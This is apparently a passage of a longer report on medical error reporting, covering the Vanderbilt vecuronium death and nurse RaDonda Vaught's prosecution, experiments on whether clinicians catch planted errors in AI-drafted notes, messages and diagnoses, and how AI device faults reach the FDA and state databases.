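### A cabinet override in Nashville

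When an alert fails to fire, staff get no warning. But there were several warnings before Charlene Murphey's death, and a dispensing cabinet had correctly recorded which drug the nurse took.

Murphey, who was 75, went into Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was improving, and her doctors wanted a PET scan, a type of whole-body imaging, to check for cancer. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which combines a federal inspection report with the hospital's response, gives these times:

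| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:47 p.m. | The cabinet's records show an order for Versed, a sedative |
| 2:49 p.m. | The pharmacy verifies the order |
| 2:59 p.m. | A nurse takes vecuronium from the cabinet on override |
| 3:29 p.m. | Staff call an emergency team to the scanning department |
| 1:07 a.m. the next day | Murphey dies after doctors withdraw life support |

Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. Doctors give it to patients who are on a ventilator.

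The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, was working as a "help-all", assisting colleagues wherever they needed it. She described what happened in a telephone interview with the inspectors, which the medical commentary site ZDoggMD reproduces. She couldn't find Versed under the patient's profile, so she switched to the override screen and typed "VE" while talking to a nurse in training. The cabinet searched by generic name, which for Versed is midazolam, so "VE" brought up vecuronium instead. Vaught picked the first drug on the list.

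The override screen showed a warning in a red box that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's red cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". The drug was a powder that Vaught had to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but didn't check the name. She then put the vial in a bag and labeled the bag as Versed.

Nurses in the scanning department had declined to give Murphey the sedative because she would need monitoring afterwards. A technician asked Murphey's own nurse, who said Murphey wouldn't need monitoring and sent Vaught. Vaught gave the injection and left. Murphey then waited alone for perhaps half an hour in a room with a camera. The technicians could see that her eyes were closed, but the picture wasn't sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. A hospital transporter eventually noticed that she was unresponsive.

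The cabinet's log recorded an override for vecuronium, with no order for it, half an hour before anyone called for help. Vaught said she reached the scanning department within about five minutes of leaving the unit. The log was accurate, but someone would have had to read it within minutes to stop the injection.

### How routine overrides were

At a nursing board hearing in 2021, Vaught testified that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day and couldn't get even a bag of fluids without one. She said that a 2017 upgrade to the hospital's record system had caused long delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around them. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Vanderbilt has never confirmed or denied this.

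Other witnesses supported part of her account. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse who testified for the prosecution, said all the hospital's nurses had delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to overcome them. Leanna Craft, a nurse educator in Vaught's unit, also said overrides were common then (Loller, 2022, *Former nurse guilty of homicide in medication error death*). But Terry Bosen, the hospital's medication safety officer for pharmacy, testified that staff had fixed the technical problems weeks before Murphey's death.

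These accounts may all be true. If nurses had spent weeks using overrides to get around delays, some probably kept doing so after the delays ended. They would also have seen the red warning box many times when nothing was wrong, making it easier to ignore. The cabinet's logs from that autumn, unlike recollections, could show how often nurses used overrides and whether the rate fell once the problems were over.

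A delay may not explain Vaught's override, because the pharmacy had verified the order for Versed ten minutes earlier. The drug may have seemed unavailable because she searched for its brand name in a list of generic names. The override bypassed the pharmacy's review and let her take a drug that no doctor had ordered.

One death also isn't enough to estimate how dangerous overrides are in general. An investigator would need to know how many overrides nurses made and how many led to the wrong drug. Another nurse might have typed "VE", taken out vecuronium, read the cap and put the vial back. Unless that nurse reported it, the hospital would have learned little from the near miss.

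### What the hospital reported and when

After the emergency, Vaught gave the bag with the vial to Murphey's nurse, who saw within about 15 minutes that it contained the wrong drug. Vaught immediately told a doctor and a nurse practitioner that she had made a mistake. The charge nurse, the unit's manager and the hospital's risk management office also learned of it. The hospital dismissed Vaught on 3 January 2018, eight days after the error.

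Federal inspectors found no entry in the medical record showing that Vaught had given either drug. She told them her manager had said the new computer system would record it automatically. A doctor did write that evening that Murphey might have received an incorrect medication that contributed to her collapse.

A Vanderbilt doctor reported the death to the county medical examiner, but apparently attributed it to bleeding and dismissed any medication error as "hearsay", according to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*. The original death certificate gave the cause as natural. Hospital staff told the inspectors that they had been open with the family about the error early on, but the hospital later reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing the death publicly.

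The hospital also didn't report the error to the state health department, though the inspectors concluded that the law required it to. Since 2009, Tennessee had required hospitals to report only abuse, neglect and misappropriation, and the inspectors classified the error as neglect. A hospital that saw the error as an honest mistake might have thought it had no duty to report it. Vanderbilt later said it was seeking further guidance from the state on which events it had to report.

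Federal and state officials learned of the death from an anonymous tip. Inspectors arrived unannounced on 31 October 2018, ten months after the death. They found that patients were still in "immediate jeopardy", a federal term for a serious and urgent threat to their safety, and that the hospital had not thoroughly analysed the causes.

The hospital had made some changes before then. In March 2018 it removed vecuronium from the list of drugs available on override. It kept a similar drug, rocuronium, on the list because it judged that delays in an emergency would be more dangerous. But it did much more after the inspection. In its correction plan, the hospital undertook to:

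- make nurses type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug
- add an on-screen warning that the patient must be on a ventilator
- wrap the vials in plastic
- require two nurses to check each dose
- review overrides for these drugs every month

Vaught and her colleagues reported the error within the hospital the same day, so silence among frontline workers can't explain why the regulators didn't know. The regulators depended on managers and doctors to pass the report on. An analysis of the state's incident reports for early 2018 would have missed this death.

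### The case against the nurse and the case against the hospital

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the case went to trial in March 2022. They argued that she had ignored her training and a series of obvious warnings, then abandoned her patient. One prosecutor compared her to a drunk driver, but said she was worse because she was effectively driving with her eyes closed. Donna Jones, a nurse and legal consultant, testified as an expert witness for the state that Vaught had fallen below the standard of care by taking the wrong drug, not reading its name, missing the red warning on the vial and not staying to watch for a reaction.

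Vaught's own statements supported much of this. She told the nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted", and jurors heard a recording in which she told investigators that she had "probably just killed a patient". She could have read the label before the injection despite the hospital's computer problems, even if every nurse at Vanderbilt used overrides daily.

Her lawyer, Peter Strianse, argued that she had made an honest mistake and that the hospital had made her a scapegoat. The hospital had let nurses find a paralysing drug by entering two letters, even though an article cited by the inspectors had warned that the most common error with such drugs was giving one by mistake. The scanning department had no barcode scanner that could have caught the mix-up. Hospital policies gave no guidance on monitoring patients after these drugs, and the help-all nurse job had no written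 description.

Some evidence for this argument came from a Tennessee Bureau of Investigation agent, who testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". The department did not discipline the hospital, and the agent had investigated only Vaught's actions. The department had at first closed Vaught's case without action too, but it later reversed that decision, and she lost her nursing licence.

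The defence also questioned whether vecuronium had caused the death. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reports that a Vanderbilt neurologist thought the brain injury alone might have killed Murphey. The medical examiner attributed the death to vecuronium but couldn't tell how much she had received, and said a small dose might not have been lethal. He had issued a new death certificate about a year after the death, without an autopsy. Prosecutors replied that her symptoms and the timing of her collapse pointed to the drug. The doctor who wrote the original certificate had also come to believe that vecuronium killed her.

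The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect. Broadly, recklessness means disregarding a known risk, while negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. The verdict is consistent with Strianse's argument that Vaught couldn't have knowingly disregarded the warnings if she believed she had the right drug. She received three years' probation, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale*.

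The two sides were partly answering different questions. A court has to decide whether one person's conduct was a crime, and Vaught's failure to read the vial is highly relevant to that. A hospital trying to prevent the next death gains more from focusing on causes it can change. It can't guarantee that every nurse will be attentive, but it can stop a two-letter search from leading to a paralysing drug. The override is weaker evidence against Vaught than the unread label, since many of her colleagues seem to have used overrides too.

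### Did the conviction deter reporting?

Nursing organisations predicted that the verdict would discourage honest error reporting. The American Nurses Association warned against "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes". AACN (2022), an association of critical-care nurses, said the verdict would make error reports less timely and less honest. Maher and Cwiek (2024), in *Criminal liability for nursing and medical harm*, argue more generally that fear of prosecution may stop clinicians from reporting errors and keep hospitals from learning from them.

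Some evidence suggests that the case changed how nurses work. Gabe Wardi, a critical care doctor in San Diego, told Fortune (2022) that a "sizeable percentage" of nurses had changed their practice to protect themselves. This is one doctor's impression, and some of the changes may have been good for patients. A nurse who read labels more carefully would be safer, but one who refused to use an override in an emergency could do harm.

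Surveys suggest that nurses commonly fear punishment even without a famous prosecution. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey of 408 nurses at hospitals in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, 53% agreed that they would rather not report a medication error than be blamed for it, and 52% feared judicial consequences. But 45% disagreed with the statement about blame, most of them strongly, and the survey measured attitudes, not how many errors the nurses had reported.

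*This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a qualitative study of nurses after the prosecution, notes that Vaught had promptly reported her error, as her employer required. Prosecutors charged her with the error and the neglect, not with reporting them, and an anonymous tip brought in the authorities. She could hardly have kept the mistake secret, because a colleague had found the vial. But these distinctions may not reassure a nurse who sees another nurse admit an error, then lose her job and licence and be convicted.

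The deterrent to reporting is probably greatest for near misses. A nurse who takes out the wrong drug and puts it back in time may be the only person who knows. Reporting the mistake means admitting to carelessness or to a broken rule, and the nurse loses nothing by staying silent.

None of these sources compares the number of incident reports before and after the verdict, so the size of any effect is unknown. A simple count could also mislead, because fewer reports might mean that nurses made fewer errors. A better measure would be the share of known errors that nurses reported. Researchers could identify errors from cabinet logs and check how many had a matching report. For example, they could look for drugs that nurses withdrew without an order and quickly returned. They would need data from several years on either side of March 2022, because COVID-19 disrupted both staffing and reporting.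 Comparing Tennessee with other states would help only if its nurses reacted more strongly, because nurses across the country followed the trial.

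## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Experimenters can measure a catch rate directly by planting errors in an AI tool's output and counting how many get through.

Records of ordinary use can't show how often clinicians miss AI errors. In 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried an AI scribe, and the vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of their notes. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that the physicians made no edits to 143 of these drafts (14.9%). The log can't show how many of the 143 contained an error that the physician missed. The physicians also rated 356 drafts and had no concerns about 68% of them, so leaving 15% unedited doesn't necessarily mean they were careless.

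A faulty tool may have a clean record because staff fix most of its errors without reporting them, or because they miss most of the errors and the harm to patients stays hidden.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty messages

In March 2026, Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the health system MedStar Health, said that 75% of physicians in simulations missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes him saying that people "generally are not very good at these vigilance-type tasks". His figure probably comes from a simulation study that MedStar researchers and others published in 2025.

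Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the set-up. Twenty practising primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained serious errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

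Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to correct each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis, which would account for Ratwani's 75%. A fairer summary of the whole simulation is the average in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, where physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

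Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of them must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated any edit as proof of careful review would have counted those edited drafts as checked.

Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use. The researchers suggested that the physicians' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. Bainbridge had made a similar argument about operators watching a reliable plant.

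The simulation suggests that people miss most faults in drafted messages. But all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies.

### Good advice, bad advice and no advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. A missed error doesn't prove automation bias, because a doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis might have reached the same one without the AI.

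In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received deliberately wrong advice on three. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

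The physicians who received wrong advice often resisted it. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If these averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the physicians were right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That is much higher than the catch rate for messages, perhaps because these physicians were asked to make a diagnosis rather than approve a finished text.

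The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes a comparison with no AI. It studied 259 clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 62% without AI and fell significantly when they saw inaccurate predictions, and they both overtreated and undertreated more patients.

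However, clinicians may not defer to computers more than to people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered clinicians' accuracy under either label. If that holds generally, having a colleague write the drafts would not remove the problem, although a colleague might make fewer or different errors.

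### Experienced readers resist more

Two experiments on medical images grouped readers by experience. In the older one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the other, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

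| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right → AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI → false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped with both mammograms and brain scans, but very experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong. Each brain scan percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so luck could partly explain why the most experienced readers completely resisted the AI's errors.

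Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. The net effect of such a tool therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

A clinician can also reach the right answer and then not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, doctors in specialist training, on breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the residents still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate. An experimenter who scored only the categories would have counted those cases as AI errors the residents had caught.

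Deferring to an AI does less total damage when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without the AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, and accuracy improved overall. This result is closer to the view that people stop most AI errors from causing harm, although dividing 12 by 120 doesn't give a miss rate, because a pathologist can be wrong with or without the AI's influence.

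### What reviewers catch in AI-written notes

A doctor checking an AI scribe's draft was at the consultation, which should make invented statements easier to spot. Some evidence from daily use suggests that clinicians do correct these drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 real encounters and found that the most common edits concerned clinical facts, such as orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Changes of style were far less common (7.2%). However, a count of edits doesn't include the errors clinicians left in.

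In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. The study checked both the drafts and the edited notes. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The physicians had an unusually good chance of noticing the error because they had already written notes on the same patients.

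Independent physicians who didn't know which notes had been edited rated the unedited drafts slightly higher for completeness and correctness than the edited versions.

Omissions are the most common type of error in many tests of AI scribes. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had people read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial products. They found 127 errors in 31 of 44 drafts, 88 of them omissions. The researchers suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors to spot, because the doctor has to remember what is missing instead of recognising something wrong on the page. They did not test how many of the errors a doctor would catch before signing.

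Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how often clinicians catch important omissions in AI summaries of medical text. Three clinicians who had the source text found 50.4% of them, in reviews averaging about 11 minutes. Another AI model decided which omissions were important, and clinicians don't always agree on that. In Seoul, when the AI had left something out, physicians writing by hand had left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, so some of the AI's omissions there probably didn't matter much.

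Omissions may not be harder for physicians to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in the patient-message simulation caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate. AI reviewers, however, are markedly weak at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs in which a second model compared a note with the transcript, and none reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect notes. The best method they developed flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones. A hospital that used an ordinary AI reviewer to check its doctors' work could easily conclude that nothing was missing when something was.

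Any catch rate also depends on what the researchers count as an error. For *One note in three* (2026), the same team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. In a sample of the notes, the share ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict a standard they applied. If researchers count trivial faults as errors, clinicians who sensibly leave them alone will appear to miss many errors.

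The interpretation that clinicians repair the AI's errors in scribe notes fits invented facts better than omissions. Even for invented facts, the clearest direct measurement is of how six physicians handled one or two sentences.

### Warnings and time

Visible cues can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six cases with or without a warning system. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

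The warnings showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgement of three other language models. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which one helped. Such a traffic light would be least useful when all the models make the same mistake, because a green light might then make a doctor more confident in the error.

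Flags had a weaker effect on the clinicians reviewing summaries. When software highlighted possible omissions, the share of omissions that the clinicians identified themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, though the increase could be due to chance. Together, the clinicians and the software identified 79.0% of omissions. But the clinicians edited invented sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had flagged them.

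Hiding doubtful advice has a different drawback. In the study of respiratory failure, withholding the inaccurate predictions reduced overall harm, but clinicians new to AI became more likely to undertreat patients who needed help, while those with experience of it did not. The newer users may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient was fine.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. Both groups in the first Pakistan trial had 75 minutes for six cases, and wrong advice still lowered the scores, so errors can get through even when physicians aren't in a great hurry. In Seoul, physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each AI-assisted note, and most still removed the invented splint. Clinicians who spent 11 minutes on each summary missed half of the omissions. The type of error may matter more than the time available, but these tests differ in too many other ways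 to be sure. A direct test would randomly give some physicians less time to check the same drafts.

### From the experiment to the clinic

Physicians who know that researchers are watching may read more carefully than they would at the end of a long clinic, which would make the measured catch rates too high. But participants also have no real patient to worry about and may never have met the person described, which could make the rates too low. A family doctor who knows that a child has diabetes might have been quicker to question the diagnosis of a stomach bug.

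The frequency of planted errors is another problem. They affected four of 18 messages, half of the diagnostic cases in Pakistan and 12 of 40 mammograms, compared with 2.3% of readings in the pathology trial. Participants who notice one error may start looking for others, but a doctor who has signed 200 good drafts in a row may no longer check carefully. Experimenters also choose how subtle the errors are, and how often participants catch a misspelled drug name is a poor guide to how often they would catch a plausible but wrong dose.

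Participants in a simulation may also have to use drafts that they would reject at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they sent. The simulation may therefore overstate how often bad messages reach patients. Editing offers only limited reassurance, though, because some physicians edited a faulty draft and left the error in.

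These experiments mainly score the final message, note or decision. A physician who replaced the stomach-bug advice with instructions to go to hospital counted as a success, whether or not they would have told anyone that the AI had missed a medical emergency. Experimenters could add a button for reporting faults and count how many physicians who corrected an error also pressed it.

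## Incident databases and surveys: what reaches overseers

A physician who corrects an AI's mistake can also report it. In principle, the hospital can forward that report to the manufacturer, which can forward it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the report can stop at any step.

### From the ward to the FDA

Suppose software for reading head scans fails to flag a bleed. A radiologist spots it a few minutes later and phones the ward, and the patient gets the right treatment on time. The radiologist can then file an incident report in the hospital's own system, where a safety team reads it and decides whether to investigate.

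The hospital may also send the report to a patient safety organisation, a federally certified body that collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. ECRI says the one it runs with ISMP has gathered more than 8 million reports. Federal law protects what hospitals tell these organisations. That probably makes hospitals more willing to share, but it also keeps the information from other overseers. Because of this protection, the inspector general of the US health department had to leave such reports out of its count in a 2025 memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

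Manufacturers and the FDA are subject to separate rules. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* covers hospitals' duties, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises manufacturers' duties.

| Who reports | Event involving a device | Reports to | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | Yes, within 10 working days |
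| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | Yes, within 10 working days |
| Hospital | Malfunction | FDA | No |
| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury | FDA | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | Yes |

The missed bleed hurt nobody, so these rules don't require the hospital to report it to anyone. The manufacturer probably would have to report it if it knew, since another missed bleed could kill someone. The FDA therefore learns of the fault only if the radiologist and the hospital both volunteer the information.

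Some software, probably including Duke's Sepsis Watch, is outside this chain altogether, because the rules apply only to products that count as medical devices.

State rules fill some of the gaps. As of October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report certain harmful events, but most covered only a narrow set of serious ones. Pennsylvania is unusual in also requiring reports of events that did no harm.

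### Where reports get lost

Clinicians who disregard bad advice from an AI tool may not think there is anything to report. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who directs research at Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, asks whether this counts as an event. She suggests that many clinicians see it as an expected part of working with AI. Babic and colleagues give the example of emergency doctors who find a triage tool useless and ignore it. The doctors wouldn't call that a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the FDA would hear about it.

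Staff may also report the problem without mentioning AI. At an event that Healthcare Innovation covered, Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health said that frontline workers may blame a safety problem on "something completely different" from the AI behind it. For example, a nurse who finds the wrong dose in a clinical note might report it as the doctor's error, not knowing that an AI scribe drafted the note. The hospital would have a report, but a search for AI faults would miss it.

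At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, investigators would have had trouble making this connection later. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's Office of Inspector General, found that the VA had no AI-specific way to report safety events caused by AI-generated documentation. According to FedScoop, the VA also couldn't identify which records staff had created with AI, so it couldn't go back and check them. The review examined an internal site where staff shared prompts for AI chat tools and found that 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical. Leaders had compared the tools to search engines and had not classed them as high-impact, a category that brings extra safety requirements. The VA agreed with the review's recommendations.

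Reporting takes time, too. If we guess that each report takes ten minutes, staff would need more than 23 hours a month to report all 140 of Robot A's rescues in the earlier example. Clinicians may also not know where to send a report about a device. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* lists unclear or fragmented reporting pathways among the likely reasons healthcare providers report so little. Other clinicians don't report because they fear blame or even prosecution.

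Finally, a fault may be too small to meet a reporting threshold, or may not be visible in any single patient. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The scores are badly wrong for the group, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient with a score of 80% has no grounds for complaint, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that a model used across the VA's hospitals produced more false positives over time. Reports about individual patients are a poor way to detect that kind of decline.

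A single report can still expose a widespread fault. The newsletter that published Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) also described a nurse whose pager worked at seven o'clock one Sunday night but later stopped receiving heart-monitor alarms. At about ten she tested the other nurses' pagers on her unit and found that none worked, so she posted a nurse at the central monitor and reported the fault. It affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. If she had posted the nurse without reporting the fault, the workaround would have protected her own patients but left the rest of the hospital without pager alarms.

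### Reports about AI devices at the FDA

Health facilities file only about 0.5% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, and voluntary reporters file about 0.7%, according to the Israeli study. Manufacturers file most of the rest. These figures somewhat understate what hospitals contribute, because a hospital that tells a manufacturer about a serious injury may prompt the manufacturer to file its own report. Still, most accounts of what happened on a ward reach the database through the device's manufacturer.

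Incident reports often don't show whether AI was to blame. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues sorted 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI and 173 (40%) unlikely to be. The other 148, about a third, contained too little information to judge. The share of problems caused by AI could therefore be as high as 60%, if AI caused all the unclear ones, or below 25%, since a "potentially related" problem may have had another cause.

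Later analyses have covered more reports but had the same problem. Babic and colleagues linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, 73% didn't say whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Reports on devices in general were more complete, with 43% missing the reporter's professional status and 22% missing the date. Location matters especially for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

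Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That share is much lower than the 25% in the 2024 analysis, but the two figures measure different things. A report can describe an AI error without using those words, and a software problem may have nothing to do with AI.

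Even the event categories can mislead. Babic and colleagues found two reports classed as deaths. Both involved the same blood glucose monitor, and the reporter did not think the device was responsible in either case. In another case, software for analysing heart scans apparently gave a false negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The company filed this as an injury, although its investigation blamed a human analyst's mistake.

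The number of reports is also a poor guide to which devices are dangerous. Two products, the glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%), but Babic and colleagues point out that their manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in its own breakdown total only 82%.) A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the people they were meant for.

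A sudden increase in reports is hard to interpret for similar reasons. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Reuters found eight reports of malfunctions or injuries from before the change and at least 100 from after it. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The increase justifies an investigation, but the AI might not be the cause. Surgeons may have used TruDi much more after 2021, and the reports don't include the number of operations.

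Most FDA-cleared AI devices have no reported adverse events. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events, all from 36 of the 691 devices it examined. The other 655 may have worked well, hospitals may have bought few of them, or staff may have put up with their faults.

Recalls offer a partial check on what goes unreported. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the recalled devices. A clean record in these databases is therefore weak evidence that a device has no serious fault. The missing reports don't prove that users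 noticed all 22 faults and didn't report them, because some manufacturers may have discovered the fault in their own tests, and a search by product name can miss reports.

The reports still carry some information. Among the 36 devices that appeared only in MAUDE, six (17%) had a recall, compared with 22 of the 826 (3%) that appeared in neither source. Popularity may explain part of that difference, since a device used in more hospitals has more chances to be both reported and recalled.

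Near misses are especially scarce. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% near misses. In Pennsylvania's database, which has a much lower reporting threshold, events without serious harm outnumber serious ones by 24 to one. The definitions differ, but that alone can't explain so large a contrast. MAUDE contains very little about AI faults that clinicians caught.

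### AI as the rescuer

In October 2025 the Patient Safety Authority said it had searched Pennsylvania's reports for events involving AI and found very few in which AI had caused or contributed to the problem. In one, a new program produced so many notifications that staff were reportedly late to identify an urgent finding. In most of the reports involving AI, it had helped to prevent or detect a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a radiologist had missed.

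This is evidence that AI catches human errors, but these cases are more likely to enter the database than cases where humans catch AI errors. When software finds a fracture that a radiologist overlooked, there is a missed diagnosis to report, and the software's role is part of the report. When a radiologist dismisses a fracture that the software wrongly flagged, the diagnosis is right from the start and there is apparently nothing to report. A database built from such reports will make AI seem to correct people more often, and need correction less often, than it does.

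The authority warns that AI events may be more common than its data suggest. Its analysts can miss a report that doesn't contain "AI" or the name of a product, and staff don't always know that a device uses AI. Workarounds are also hard to find because, as Jones notes, it is difficult to predict every way someone might describe one.

### Harm that hospitals didn't record

Researchers need a second way of finding the same events to estimate how many a reporting system misses. The best recent American comparison comes from the health department's inspector general. Its reviewers read the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged from hospitals in October 2018 and found 299 cases of harm. They then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured those events, and the hospitals answered for 266 of them.

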